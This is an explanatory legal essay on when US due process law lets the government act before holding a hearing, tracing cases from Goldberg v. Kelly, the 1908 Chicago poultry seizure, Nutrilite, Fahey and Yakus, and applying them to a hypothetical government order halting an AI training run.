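# When the US government may act first and hold the hearing later: the case law on summary action, and its application to a halt of AI training

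## The right to be heard first, and the exception for summary action

In United States constitutional law, summary action is government action that takes effect before the affected party has had any hearing. Examples include a health officer seizing spoiled food from a warehouse and an inspector ordering a mine to stop digging at once. Before officials take someone's property or suspend a licence, they normally have to let that person answer the case for doing so. But the Supreme Court has upheld summary action in several cases, including ones involving bad poultry in 1908, dangerous mines in 1981 and indicted bankers in 1988.

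The same cases would bear on a training halt, meaning a government order, effective on receipt, to stop a training run. A training run is the computation, lasting days to months, that produces or further trains an AI model. Courts developed the doctrine in cases about food, banks and mines, so applying it to AI requires first working out which features of those cases determined whether the government could act before holding a hearing.

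### The two Due Process Clauses

The Fifth Amendment, which took effect in 1791, bars the federal government from depriving anyone "of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law" (National Constitution Center, *Fifth Amendment*). The Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the Civil War, applies nearly the same words to the states, and also covers cities and counties because they act under state authority.

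According to the Constitution Annotated (2022), the Library of Congress's treatise on constitutional case law, the Supreme Court reads the two due process clauses as setting the same limits. A ruling about a city welfare office is therefore good authority on what a federal agency must do. The clauses also protect corporations, but Justia's *Due Process of Law* page notes that various decisions confine the "liberty" in the Fourteenth Amendment to natural persons, so a company that objects to an order will usually plead that it has lost property.

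The due process clauses protect people from the "mistaken or unjustified deprivation", not from every deprivation. The phrase is the Supreme Court's, quoted in the Constitution Annotated's *Fourteenth Amendment* (2022) chapter. A deprivation is the loss, even temporary, of life, liberty or property through government action, and it is erroneous if it would not have occurred had officials found the facts correctly. Much of the argument about timing concerns such errors, because a prior hearing can catch a mistake before it does harm, while a later one (a "post-deprivation hearing") can only repair the harm, if it is repairable.

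### What a court asks, and in what order

In a due process case, a judge first decides whether the complainant has a protected interest. The Supreme Court held in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) that someone who merely hopes for a government benefit has none, so the government owes that person no hearing before or after it acts.

The government must also have taken that interest. Private conduct does not count, and the Court held in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986) that an official's negligent act causing an unintended loss falls outside the clause. The right to a hearing also depends on whether the government has acted against somebody in particular. According to the Constitution Annotated, people harmed by a new statute cannot complain that the legislature never heard them, and an agency that writes regulations of general application need not hold a hearing for each company they affect. By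 that logic, a law capping the size of every developer's training runs would need no hearing. An order telling one developer to stop tonight is directed at a named party, so it would ordinarily need one at some point. A rule drafted to cover only three or four companies would be harder to classify, because the Court weighs several factors when a regulation falls on an identifiable class.

The judge then decides what procedure is due and when. The core requirement is notice and a hearing before an impartial decision-maker. Further requirements vary with the stakes, and since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Court has determined them in civil cases by weighing the private interest, the risk of error and the government's interest. The hearing must normally come before the deprivation.

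### The default rule at full strength: Goldberg v. Kelly

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) is the best single case for seeing how the default works, because the parties disputed little except whether the hearing had to come before welfare payments stopped. New York City's Commissioner of Social Services accepted that due process applied to the payments and that a recipient was entitled to a full hearing afterward.

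The case began with 20 named plaintiffs in New York City. Fourteen had lost, or were about to lose, aid under a federally supported programme for families with dependent children, and six were in the same position under the state's own Home Relief programme. One of the six, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments because he refused counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. Officials restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint, but never determined whether he used drugs.

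When the plaintiffs sued, New York required no notice or hearing before ending someone's aid. The state and city then adopted the procedure that the Court reviewed. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient was eligible first had to discuss those doubts with her. If the caseworker still thought her ineligible and a unit supervisor agreed, the supervisor sent her a letter giving the reasons. She had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could submit a written statement, with a lawyer's help if she had one. If the reviewing official upheld the decision, aid stopped immediately. She could then ask for what the statute called a "fair hearing" before an independent state officer, where she could appear in person, give evidence and cross-examine witnesses. If she won, the state paid her everything it had withheld.

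The Court found even these protections inadequate, over three dissents. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, accepted the seven days' notice and the content of the letter, but objected that a recipient could not speak to the official who made the final decision, or question the witnesses against her, until the money had stopped. Most recipients, he wrote, lacked the education to argue effectively on paper and could not get professional help. A recipient also could not adjust a written statement to the points that turned out to matter to the decision-maker, and written statements are a poor way to judge whether somebody is telling the truth. The caseworker could not be trusted to present the recipient's side, having usually gathered the facts against her.

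So the Court required an oral hearing before termination, with these elements:

- timely notice that gives the reasons;
- a chance to appear, present evidence and argument, and cross-examine adverse witnesses;
- permission to bring a lawyer, though the state need not supply one;
- an impartial decision-maker who took no part in the decision under review, who relies only on the evidence at the hearing and the legal rules, and who states his reasons.

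It did not require a trial. The state did not need a complete record, formal findings or a fixed order of proof, because the later "fair hearing" would provide a full review.

Brennan reasoned that a later hearing was not enough, even though a recipient who won it got all her money back, because cutting off aid during the dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". A person looking for food and rent is also badly placed to fight a welfare bureaucracy, so the deprivation itself makes the later hearing less likely to correct the error. The city's only competing interest was in saving money and staff time. The Court granted that prior hearings would cost something and that the city would probably never recover sums paid to ineligible people in the meantime, but it thought that prompt hearings and better use of staff could keep the cost down.

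Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would now have to keep paying money "it does not owe, never has owed, and never could owe". He also complained that the majority had simply weighed interests, with "nothing that indicates what tomorrow's balance will be". The second complaint has held up well, since six years later, in *Mathews*, the Court struck the balance the other way for disability benefits.

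*Goldberg* is a weaker precedent for a company than it first looks. The U.S. Supreme Court called the welfare recipient's destitution the crucial factor, and said it was absent for a blacklisted government contractor, a dismissed public employee or a taxpayer denied an exemption. A large AI developer has more in common with the contractor than with the welfare recipient. It can still invoke the general expectation of notice and a hearing before a deprivation, but it cannot claim the destitution that made the recipient's case so strong.

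The opinion also allows for summary action. In a footnote, Brennan quoted a federal appeals court's statement that officials may take "summary action pending a later hearing" when the public faces harm and they can reasonably treat the private interest as less important. His examples included unfit food, a mislabelled vitamin product and wartime price controls. The Constitution Annotated describes the exception in similar terms and limits it to "rare and extraordinary situations" of imminent harm to the public. Yet its examples include the collection of government revenue, which involves no such harm. Either the exception is broader than its usual wording suggests, or it is several exceptions under one name.

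### How little can count as a hearing

There are usually options between a courtroom trial and no hearing at all. *Fair Hearing*, an encyclopedia entry by Stephen Yeazell (1986), describes a requirement that takes many forms but rests on one basic idea, that people whom a decision is about to hurt have a right to know why and to respond. Many other procedures can be added to these or left out.

*Some Kind of Hearing* (1975), by the federal appeals judge Henry Friendly, divides a hearing into its elements. The list, as given by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, begins with an unbiased tribunal, notice of the proposed action and its grounds, and an opportunity to argue against it. It later includes the rights to call witnesses, to see the opposing evidence and to cross-examine, followed by a decision based only on the evidence, a lawyer and a record. A full trial-type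 hearing has all of these elements. New York's written review in *Goldberg* had only a few, but it was still a kind of prior hearing.

The Court has also approved procedures that require a short exchange before the deprivation and a full hearing after it. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), it held that a public employee was due notice and some opportunity to respond before being dismissed, with a full hearing afterward and back pay if he won. In *Brock v. Roadway Express* (1987), a plurality of the justices concluded that a federal agency could order a company to reinstate a whistleblower before a full evidentiary hearing, provided that the agency first told the company the substance of the charges and let it respond informally.

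How limited the early exchange may be depends partly on what is in dispute. *Goldberg* depended on contested facts about people's lives and on recipients who could not write persuasively. Brennan expressly left open whether written argument alone would suffice where the facts are agreed, or where the question of law does not depend on them. A technology company with a legal department could answer in writing, probably within a day. Officials who wanted to stop a training run with weeks left to go would therefore have to explain why they could not wait even for a written answer, which is harder than explaining why they could not wait for a trial.

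### Objections that a hearing cannot cure

Procedural due process concerns how the government decides. A company fighting an order will usually raise other objections too, and these need separate analysis because even a flawless hearing would not resolve them.

A court may strike down an order because no statute authorises it. Courts prefer this ground because it spares them a constitutional ruling. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) the Court struck down the Defense Department's procedure for clearing contractors' employees because neither a law nor a presidential order had authorised it. The Constitution Annotated reads the opinion as hinting that the Court would have found the procedure contrary to the Due Process Clause even if it had been authorised. In *Peters v. Hobby* (1955) a loyalty board had reopened the case of a man it had already cleared twice, and the Court set aside its finding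 as beyond the board's delegated powers. An official who halted a training run without statutory power would probably lose on the same ground, and the court might never reach the question of the hearing.

A free-speech objection challenges what the government may restrain, whatever procedure it follows. Companies can raise this objection. According to Justia, a newspaper corporation defeated a state law in 1936 on the ground that it infringed the liberty of the press. A developer might argue that training a model, or publishing its output, is protected expression. If a court agreed, the government would have to justify the restraint itself as well as its timing.

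The remaining objection comes from the last clause of the Fifth Amendment, "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". An owner who relies on it can demand payment even if she accepts that the official had authority and that the hearing was fair and held at the right time. An owner who wins a due process claim, by contrast, may get a hearing and still lose the property once officials prove their case.

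### The steps of a summary action

Every summary action that a court might later review follows the same sequence. New York's welfare scheme illustrates every part of it, though it was not a pure example, because the recipient got a letter and a written review before the payments stopped.

1. Something triggers the action. In New York it was a caseworker's doubt about eligibility; elsewhere it has been an indictment, or an inspector's sight of a hazard.
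2. An official finds that the trigger meets the standard in the statute. The caseworker could only recommend, and a supervisor had to concur. The less the affected party can say at this stage, the more depends on who the official is and how tightly the statute confines the decision.
3. The order takes effect and the deprivation begins. Where there has been no notice, this is also when the party learns that there is a case against it.
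4. The party gets its later hearing. New York's rules promised one within 10 working days of a request and a decision within 12 more, but the U.S. Supreme Court noted a concession at oral argument that officials did not keep to those limits.
5. A party that wins receives a remedy. In *City of Los Angeles v. David* (2003), a motorist waited 27 days for a hearing over a $134.50 charge for retrieving his towed car, and the Court found the delay reasonable, since the city could make up for it by adding interest to any refund. The welfare recipients in *Goldberg* stood to get all their money back too, and it was not enough, because they had to eat in the meantime.

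## Seizing food and drugs before a hearing

The unfit food and the mislabelled vitamins in *Goldberg*'s footnote come from two earlier U.S. Supreme Court cases, *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908) and *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950). In each, a company complained that officials could take its goods without hearing from it first, and the Court ruled that a court case afterwards was enough. But the two cases differed greatly in the danger involved and in the later hearing the company could expect.

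### Forty-seven barrels of poultry

North American kept other firms' food in a cold storage warehouse in Chicago. It received about $20,000 worth of goods each day and usually held about $2 million worth. Around 2 October 1906, it took in 47 barrels of poultry from a wholesale dealer. City health officials came that day, claimed that the poultry had gone bad, and demanded the barrels so they could destroy them.

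They relied on section 1161 of the city's code, which required anyone storing food to keep it wholesome. Inspectors could enter at any time, and if they found putrid, decayed, poisoned or infected food, they had a duty to "forthwith seize, condemn and destroy" it. The section did not provide for notice to the owner or for a hearing.

When the company refused, the officials blockaded the warehouse. They said they would let no goods in or out, and would arrest anyone who tried to move any, until the company gave up the poultry. The company asked a federal court for an injunction, an order forbidding these actions. The city replied that the company had no case even if its allegations were true, and the trial court dismissed the suit on that basis. So when the case reached the Supreme Court, nobody had proved that the poultry was bad, and the justices were ruling on a complaint that said it was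 wholesome and would keep for another three months.

Justice Rufus Peckham, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, thought the blockade "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". But the company's lawyer did not press the point, because he wanted a ruling on whether the city could seize and destroy food without a prior hearing. The decision therefore does not support closing a whole business to make it surrender one item. A government that shut down all of a developer's computers to stop one training run would have to explain why Peckham's remark did not apply.

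The company's main argument was that there was no emergency, because the frozen poultry would stay in the same condition long enough for the city to give notice and hold a hearing.

Peckham first gave a practical answer, that somebody might remove the food from the warehouse before the city could hold a hearing. To prevent this, the city would probably have to post a guard, possibly for a long time, and the guard might fail. This argument is not very convincing on the facts alleged, since the city's men were already preventing anything from leaving the building.

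His other answer, which has mattered more, was that it was largely up to the legislature whether to hold a hearing before destroying unfit food. If the emergency was one that would "fairly appeal to the reasonable discretion of the legislature", the courts would not review the choice. On this view a judge asks whether a reasonable legislature could have decided that bad food, as a class, should not wait, rather than whether these 47 barrels could have waited. The Court gave Chicago's ordinance the same deference as a state statute, because the state legislature had granted the city the power to adopt it.

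The company also argued that rotten food still has some value for uses other than eating. Peckham dismissed that value as incidental where the owner was plainly keeping the food to sell as food. Justice David Brewer dissented without giving reasons.

### A later suit in place of a prior hearing

Peckham could leave so much to the legislature because the inspectors' finding did not bind the owner. An owner could sue the officials who destroyed his food. To escape liability, they had to prove to a jury that the food had in fact been unwholesome, and a sincere belief that it was bad was no defence.

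Peckham took much of this from state cases. In one, *Miller v. Horton*, a Massachusetts board of health had ordered the killing of a horse that it thought had glanders, a contagious disease. The Massachusetts court accepted that such an emergency might leave no time for a hearing. But if the statute did not provide for paying the owner of a healthy animal, it left the officials to "proceed at their peril". Holding officials personally liable compensates owners for mistakes and gives inspectors a strong reason to avoid them. It therefore gives owners some of the protection of a prior hearing, even though they are heard only after the animal is killed.

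Peckham also relied on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lawton v. Steele* (1894). New York had declared illegally used fishing nets a public nuisance, told its game protectors to destroy them, and barred any suit for damages. The Court upheld the statute but said that an owner whose nets had not been used illegally could still sue for their value, and that the official would bear the burden of proof. Peckham explained in 1908 that the bar on damages covered only nets that had actually been used illegally.

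The storage company's lawyer had argued that the owners' suit would fail because, once the city destroyed the poultry, they would have no evidence that it had been good. The U.S. Supreme Court did not directly answer this argument. Putting the burden of proof on the officials helps the owners, since an inspector who kept no sample has lost evidence too. But the inspector can still testify about what he saw and smelled, and the owner may have no evidence to rebut him.

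### What official immunity has done to the remedy

The suit that Peckham had in mind is much harder to win today. Fallon's *Bidding Farewell to Constitutional Torts* describes how early American courts applied the same law to officials as to private citizens. A person whose property an official had seized could sue for trespass, and the official's claim of authority failed if he had acted unlawfully. In *Little v. Barreme*, for example, the Supreme Court held a captain liable for seizing a ship even though he was following the president's orders, because the orders were unlawful. Some early decisions, however, were more lenient toward officials.

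The Court later developed special immunities for officials. The most important here is qualified immunity, which generally protects an official from damages in a constitutional case unless he broke a rule that was already clearly established. Under the 1908 approach, an inspector who destroyed good poultry had to pay for it. Qualified immunity depends on whether a reasonable official would have known that he was acting illegally, so an inspector who made an honest mistake about the poultry will often not be liable. In *United Pet Supply, Inc. v. City of Chattanooga*, a federal appeal, for example, the people who had removed a pet shop's animals and revoked its permit without a prior hearing raised qualified immunity against every claim.

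Commentators disagree about how far the remedy has shrunk. *Unqualified Immunity and the Betrayal of Butz v. Economou* (2022), published by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against official immunity, argues that federal officials once faced strict liability for exceeding their authority and now have nearly absolute protection. Fallon defends the main outlines of immunity doctrine, but he too thinks the Court has recently taken it too far.

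The old suits also had limits. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2020) points out that an official who stayed within his authority owed nothing, however unreasonably he had used it. Congress eventually created other routes to compensation, first through what became the Court of Claims and later through the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some damages suits against the United States. So an owner who cannot recover from an official may have a claim against the government, but whether that claim is as good as the one Peckham described depends on the statute.

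In *Adams v. City of Milwaukee* (1913), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide whether officials may still destroy food before a hearing when the law bars the owner from suing afterward. A dairy farmer challenged an ordinance under which health officers destroyed milk that did not meet the city's rules. The ordinance provided that an officer who destroyed milk in good faith should be "held harmless in damage", and the farmer objected that this removed the remedy on which the poultry decision rested. The Court called the question premature because nobody had destroyed any of his milk and the Wisconsin courts had not yet interpreted the clause.

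Peckham called the owner "amply protected" because the owner could sue afterward, so his argument is much weaker when the owner cannot sue. A court that took his reasoning seriously would ask what remedy had replaced the suit.

### The vitamin supplement

*Ewing* concerned a much milder danger. Mytinger & Casselberry was the national distributor of Nutrilite, a supplement of alfalfa, watercress, parsley and synthetic vitamins, together with mineral tablets. No one claimed that it was harmful, but the government objected to a sales booklet called *How to Get Well and Stay Well*. An edition in use in 1947 claimed that Nutrilite had "cured or greatly helped" a long list of ailments, including asthma, deafness and worry over small things. The company later removed the direct claims of a cure, but added case histories in which customers found relief from conditions including diabetes.

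Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the government could seize a misbranded product by bringing a "libel", a suit against the goods themselves. It could normally bring only one such suit at a time over the same alleged misbranding. It could bring more than one if the responsible administrator found, without a hearing, probable cause to believe that the product was dangerous to health, or that its labelling was fraudulent or materially misleading to the injury of the buyer. Officials found probable cause to believe that three successive versions of the booklet were materially misleading to the injury of the buyer, and eleven seizures followed within a few months.

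The company sued to stop them. In *Mytinger & Casselberry v. Ewing* (1949), a special three-judge panel of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed that the provision was unconstitutional as applied to misleading labels, and barred further seizures. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to two, though Justice Harold Burton, one of the six, concurred only in the result.

Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, reasoned that the finding of probable cause had no effect by itself. It only allowed the Attorney General to bring additional suits, and he could refuse. If he did sue, the company would get its hearing in court, where it could demand a jury and contest the charge in full. Douglas admitted that the seizures could do a business irreparable damage before then, but he said an indictment could too, and a grand jury indicts people without hearing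 from them. Where only property was at stake, due process required an opportunity for a hearing "at some stage".

The comparison with indictments is helpful but limited, because a grand jury is separate from the prosecutor, while the officials who found probable cause against Nutrilite belonged to the agency that wanted the seizures. The only outside check before the seizures was review by the Attorney General, who was the government's own lawyer.

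As a later hearing, the libel suit has an advantage for the owner over the one in the poultry case. The government has to start it and bring its evidence to court, so the owner does not have to find an official to sue or overcome official immunity. The disadvantage is that an owner who wins may get back only the goods.

### Many seizures over one booklet

Neither dissenter argued that Congress had to require a prior hearing. Justice Robert Jackson assumed that the statute was valid as written, and asked whether officials had misused it. The trial court had made 43 findings of fact after a long trial, and Jackson complained that the majority neither criticised them nor dealt with the main issue they raised: whether the government may bring many suits to destroy a business before it can defend itself in any of them. Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the majority about the Constitution and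 the statute, but thought a company must still be able to show in court that an agency had gone beyond the widest bounds of fair discretion.

The findings of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia help to explain why Jackson was worried. The court found that the official who authorised the first seizures had not read the whole booklet. When the company learned which pages he objected to, it told its agents to cut them out, and its lawyer wrote to the agency asking it to send him any future objections. The agency did not answer, and made a second seizure a week later. An internal memorandum set out a plan to "keep the pressure" on the company. The goods seized in ten of the suits were worth $6,822.17, while the company was losing about $100,000 in sales every month.

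The trial court also found that there was no emergency and that the booklets were not misleading. The second finding deserves some caution, because Douglas held that the court had no jurisdiction to review the officials' decision. The proper place to argue about the booklet was in the libel suits, and if there were too many of them, the statute let the company ask for a single consolidated trial.

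That trial never happened. Five months after the Supreme Court ruled, Chief Judge Fake was still considering, in *United States v. 91 Packages, More or Less, Nutrilite Food Supplement* (1950), motions to consolidate ten of the suits. The company wanted them heard in Southern California, near its headquarters. The National Library of Medicine's *Alleged misbranding of Nutrilite Food Supplement*, a copy of the government's notice of the case, records that the court sent them to Northern California instead, and that they ended in consent decrees giving the product to charities. A separate government action to restrain shipments also ended by consent, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Action to enjoin and restrain interstate shipment of Nutrilite Food Supplement* (1951). The hearing that made the seizures constitutional was available, but the company settled first. It is hard to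 know how much the pressure influenced that decision.

### How serious the danger must be

The cases set no clear minimum for how serious the harm must be. Douglas expressly refused to distinguish poison from misleading labels. He said that the labels did more damage for all the Court knew, and that Congress should decide. If that is right, a legislature can authorise summary action against almost any harm to consumers that it reasonably takes seriously.

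*Adams* relaxes the requirement in another way. Milwaukee required anyone sending milk in from outside the city to file a certificate that the cows had passed a tuberculin test. Inspectors could destroy any milk that lacked a certificate, even if it was good. The farmer said his herd was healthy as far as he could tell and the test was worthless. But about 28,000 gallons came in daily from more than 10,000 cows, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the city could not examine it all. An inspector is unlikely to be wrong about whether a certificate is on file, but the rule will still condemn some good milk, and a later hearing about the certificate would not help its owner.

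In each of these cases a legislature or city council had named the harm in advance and told officials what to do about it, so the decisions do not establish that officials have the same freedom when they act on their own judgment. The Court was also less deferential in *Lawton*, where it said that a legislature's view of what the public interest requires is "subject to the supervision of the courts". That is hard to reconcile with Peckham's statement 14 years later that courts could not review a reasonable decision to dispense with a hearing. The Court did not explain how a judge should tell whether a legislature has been reasonable. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), it set more general conditions for acting before a hearing, based partly on these cases.

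### Destruction and temporary seizure

The U.S. Supreme Court has never quite said in these cases that it demands more before officials destroy property than before they impound it, though *Lawton* comes close. The nets there were worth $15 each, and going to court to condemn one would have cost more than the net. The Court contrasted them with a smuggler's ship. It said that letting a customs officer destroy a ship on his own authority would be dangerous, and that the owner could rightly complain of a denial of due process.

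In a dissent that Brewer and Justice Stephen Field joined, Chief Justice Melville Fuller objected to destroying the nets. He pointed out that officials could have ended the illegal fishing by taking the nets out of the water and keeping them. He argued that destruction is unnecessary if detention fully protects the public, and that the low value of the property does not change the principle.

Milwaukee had a good answer to that argument, because milk spoils quickly. Holding it at the depots until a court could rule would have left it, in the Wisconsin court's words, "reeking and rotting". Chicago's answer was much weaker, because the poultry was in cold storage. Peckham also did not mention the limit on value that the Court had suggested in *Lawton*. The poultry case is therefore the strongest authority for destroying property that officials could have held, and so the most vulnerable if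 a later court requires a stronger justification for irreversible action.

Even so, the distinction between destruction and temporary seizure is of limited use, because a seizure can also make goods worthless to their owner. Nutrilite's distributor complained that its product lost potency with time, as the National Library of Medicine's *Suit for injunction to restrain prosecution of pending seizures* records, and the trial court found that the seized stock would be unsaleable if the government ever returned it. The officials also admitted that no law allowed them to compensate the company for its losses if the company won. An owner of good poultry in 1908 could sue for its full value after the city destroyed it, whereas the distributor could hope only to recover its old stock.

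## Taxes, failing banks and wartime controls

The Supreme Court has upheld summary action to keep spoiled poultry from poisoning people while its owner waited for a hearing. It has also upheld summary action where nobody was in physical danger but the government needed money, was dealing with a troubled bank, or was fighting a war. These cases are harder to limit than the food cases, because a government can nearly always say that it needs money or that the economy is at risk.

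### Collecting the tax first

In *Phillips v. Commissioner* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a procedure for collecting a disputed federal tax before a court had ruled on whether the taxpayer owed it. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote for a unanimous Court, and the Court later quoted the central passage in *Bowles v. Willingham* (1944). He said that where only property rights are involved, "mere postponement of the judicial enquiry is not a ...", provided that the taxpayer eventually gets an adequate ruling on what he owes. He added that courts often decide property rights late when the government must meet its needs immediately.

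The argument depends on the kind of loss as much as on the government's need. If officials collect too much tax, the government can refund it, and the taxpayer ends up close to where he would have been. The taxpayer in *Phillips* also had some warning. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Yakus v. United States* (1944) lists *Phillips* among the cases that allowed a limited time to seek administrative relief, which in *Phillips* was 60 days.

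*Phillips* is not easy to reconcile with *Goldberg*, where saving money was not a good enough reason to act first. Part of the reason for the difference is that the welfare recipient was destitute. The government's need was probably different too. As with the poultry, the urgency came from the whole class of cases. The government could easily wait for any one taxpayer, but it might run short of money if it had to win a lawsuit before collecting each disputed tax.

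A government defending a training halt could cite Brandeis's point that a hearing may be postponed, but not his reason for acting quickly, because a halt raises no revenue. It would also have to show that a later hearing was adequate for a developer that had lost weeks of computing time, which is harder to give back than money.

### Bank shareholders and conservators

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Coffin Brothers & Co. v. Bennett* (1928) concerned a failed bank in Georgia, the Richland State Bank, which closed in July 1926 and turned its affairs over to the state's Superintendent of Banks. In September he notified the shareholders that each owed an assessment equal to the full par value of his stock, the amount needed to pay the depositors.

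If a shareholder did not pay after this notice, the superintendent could issue an "execution", an order to enforce the debt against the shareholder's property. The execution created a lien on that property from the day it was issued, although no judge had ruled that the shareholder owed anything. Several shareholders sued to stop the process and lost.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, answered that a shareholder could file an "affidavit of illegality" and then try every possible defence in court. The Georgia courts regarded the execution as only a way to start a lawsuit. If a shareholder never asked for a trial, the state did not need a judgment against him. So a legislature may leave the affected party to request the later hearing, as long as that hearing is a full one. The summary action in this case was mild, though, because a lien leaves the owner in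 possession of his property.

*Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947) went much further, since officials took over an entire institution. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts that on 20 May 1946 the Federal Home Loan Bank Administration, without notice or a hearing, appointed a conservator for the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association in California. The conservator took control at once. According to Barrett (2020), in *Ex parte Fahey (1947)*, the agency's grounds were that the association was violating laws, had unfit management and was jeopardising the interests of its members, its creditors and the public.

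Shareholders sued on the association's behalf. A special three-judge district court ruled for them without a trial, mainly because it found that Congress had delegated legislative power unconstitutionally. The court removed the conservator and restored the old managers. It also permanently barred the agency from holding the administrative hearing that was to follow the seizure. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947).

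Justice Robert Jackson, who would dissent in the Nutrilite case three years later, wrote the opinion. He called the procedure drastic, but he thought it impossible to preserve a bank's credit during an investigation, and he noted that supervisors had almost always acted in this summary way. A prior hearing could cause the harm that officials wanted to prevent, because depositors who hear that officials doubt their bank may rush to withdraw their money, and even a sound bank can fail as a result.

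This is a stronger reason for acting first than the need for tax revenue, but it covers fewer cases. The government could use it to defend a training halt only if advance notice would itself be dangerous, for example because the developer might copy the model to computers beyond the government's reach. Jackson's appeal to custom would not help the government much, because banks had long been supervised this way and AI developers have not.

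There is also some reason to doubt that summary action protected the association's credit. A later appeals court opinion in the same dispute, *Home Loan Bank Board v. Mallonee*, records the shareholders' claims that the conservatorship had caused large withdrawals and that officials had seized the association in retaliation for its opposition to an earlier seizure in Los Angeles. No trial had tested these allegations when the Supreme Court ruled in 1947, but retaliation is the kind of motive that a neutral decision-maker might detect at a prior hearing.

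### Property believed to belong to an enemy

During the First World War, Congress let the executive seize enemy property in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld such seizures in early 1921 in *Central Union Trust Co. v. Garvan* and *Stoehr v. Wallace*. In *Stoehr*, the Alien Property Custodian, the official in charge of seized enemy assets, had taken 14,900 shares in a New Jersey textile company, Botany Worsted Mills, as the property of a German corporation. The plaintiffs claimed the shares and tried to prevent their sale.

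The statute required the executive to determine that property was enemy-owned before seizing it, but no court reviewed that determination first. The official could be wrong, and an American or a neutral might lose property for a time. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this risk because Congress had provided for the return of property taken by mistake. In *Behn, Meyer & Co. v. Miller* (1925), the Court read that provision generously, holding that anyone who had never been an enemy or an enemy's ally could recover their property, whether or not the seizure was lawful.

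So even in wartime, the Court relied on a remedy that could return the property itself. Shares are easier to return than a business opportunity. A developer that got its computers back after six months would still have lost six months of training time.

### How officials fixed a price or a rent in 1942

The Emergency Price Control Act of 1942 set up the most elaborate scheme in this group of cases. It put an Administrator appointed by the President in charge of prices across the economy. He could cap the price of a commodity when he judged that it had risen or threatened to rise in a way inconsistent with the Act's purposes, which included preventing hoarding, protecting people on fixed incomes and avoiding a collapse in values after the war.

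The Price Administrator had to consult industry representatives so far as practicable, and to consider the prevailing prices of the first half of October 1941, adjusted for general changes in costs and profits. He had to judge the new price "generally fair and equitable" and publish a statement of his considerations. He did not have to hold a hearing. Sellers got notice when the regulation appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The regulation in *Yakus*, issued on 10 December 1942, capped wholesale prices for cuts of beef and veal at slightly above their level in late March of that year.

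Rent orders took longer. On 28 April 1942 the Administrator designated 28 areas, including Macon, Georgia, where defence work had driven up rents. He recommended holding rents at their 1 April 1941 level and gave state and local authorities 60 days to act. When they did not, he imposed caps from 1 July. For a home first let between 1 April 1941 and 1 July 1942, the cap was the first rent charged, but a local rent director could lower it if it exceeded April 1941 rents for comparable homes.

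Mrs Willingham of Macon owned three apartments of this kind. In June 1943 the rent director wrote to her that he proposed to lower their rents, and explained why. She sent objections and affidavits. He replied that he would go ahead, and she sued in a Georgia court before he could issue the order. Lawyers cite *Willingham* for the rule that no prior hearing was necessary, and the U.S. Supreme Court did uphold the Act on that basis. But she had received notice, reasons and a chance to answer in writing, which resembles the short written exchange that the Court later accepted in employment cases.

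### Challenging an order

Someone who thought a price or rent regulation invalid had only one way to challenge it:

1. He had 60 days from the day of issue to file a protest with the Administrator, setting out his objections and written evidence. After that he could protest only on grounds that had arisen since.
2. The Administrator had to respond within 30 days of the protest or 90 days of the regulation, whichever was later. He could grant the protest, deny it, set it for a hearing or invite more evidence. If he denied it, he had to give his grounds and disclose the economic data of which he had taken official notice.
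3. The objector then had 30 days to complain to the Emergency Court of Appeals, a special court of federal judges whom the Chief Justice selected. It could set a regulation aside only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or capricious, and it could not suspend the regulation while it considered the case.
4. If the objector won, the judgment took effect after 30 days, or later if someone asked the Supreme Court to review it.

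The government could prosecute violators or seek injunctions in ordinary courts, and sellers also risked suits for triple damages. In any of these cases, a defendant could argue that the Act itself was unconstitutional, but the Act barred the judge from considering whether a *regulation* was valid. In *Woods v. Hills* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the bar covered even a rent order for an individual property.

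This combination was at issue in *Yakus*. A federal court in Massachusetts convicted several beef dealers of wilfully selling above the maximum prices. The jury found that they had done so within eight days of the regulation's issue. The dealers offered to prove that even the most efficient wholesaler would lose money at those prices, but the judge excluded the evidence as irrelevant. They could no longer file a protest either, because the 60-day deadline had passed before they were indicted.

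### Why the Court upheld the convictions

The Court affirmed by six votes to three. Chief Justice Harlan Fiske Stone began with a narrow reason. Because the dealers had never used the protest procedure, they could win only by showing that it was incapable of giving anyone due process. He did not think they could show this, because the Administrator could extend the time for evidence and hold an oral hearing where written evidence was inadequate, and the Emergency Court could correct the Administrator's errors. A protester whom the Administrator treated unfairly could bring his own case.

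Stone then defended the rule that courts could not suspend a regulation while it was being challenged. Congress knew that disputes over utility rates had a long history of delay. If any of 85 district courts could have suspended a price cap, with appeals running through 11 appeals courts, prices would have differed from place to place, which he thought would make inflation worse. He called the harm from late or unequal price control "beyond repair". Judges had always been free to refuse to suspend an order if the delay would harm the public in a way that money could not repair, and Stone reasoned that Congress could make the same choice in advance for every case.

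He also pointed out that nobody had to break the law to test it. The Act did not force anyone to sell, so a dealer could stop selling, file a protest and wait. The Administrator could suspend the regulation himself in the meantime. Stopping sales would have been hard for a dealer whose whole business was wholesale beef, but he could challenge the price without risking prison.

In the opinion's most quoted sentence, the U.S. Supreme Court said more generally that a legislature may permit summary action "when justified by compelling public interest", as long as judges can decide afterwards whether it was valid. Stone's examples included taxes, abandoned property, unfit food, war supplies and enemy assets. He added that the government could temporarily restrain even personal liberty, and cited *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), which had upheld a curfew on Japanese Americans and which few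 readers today would find a persuasive example.

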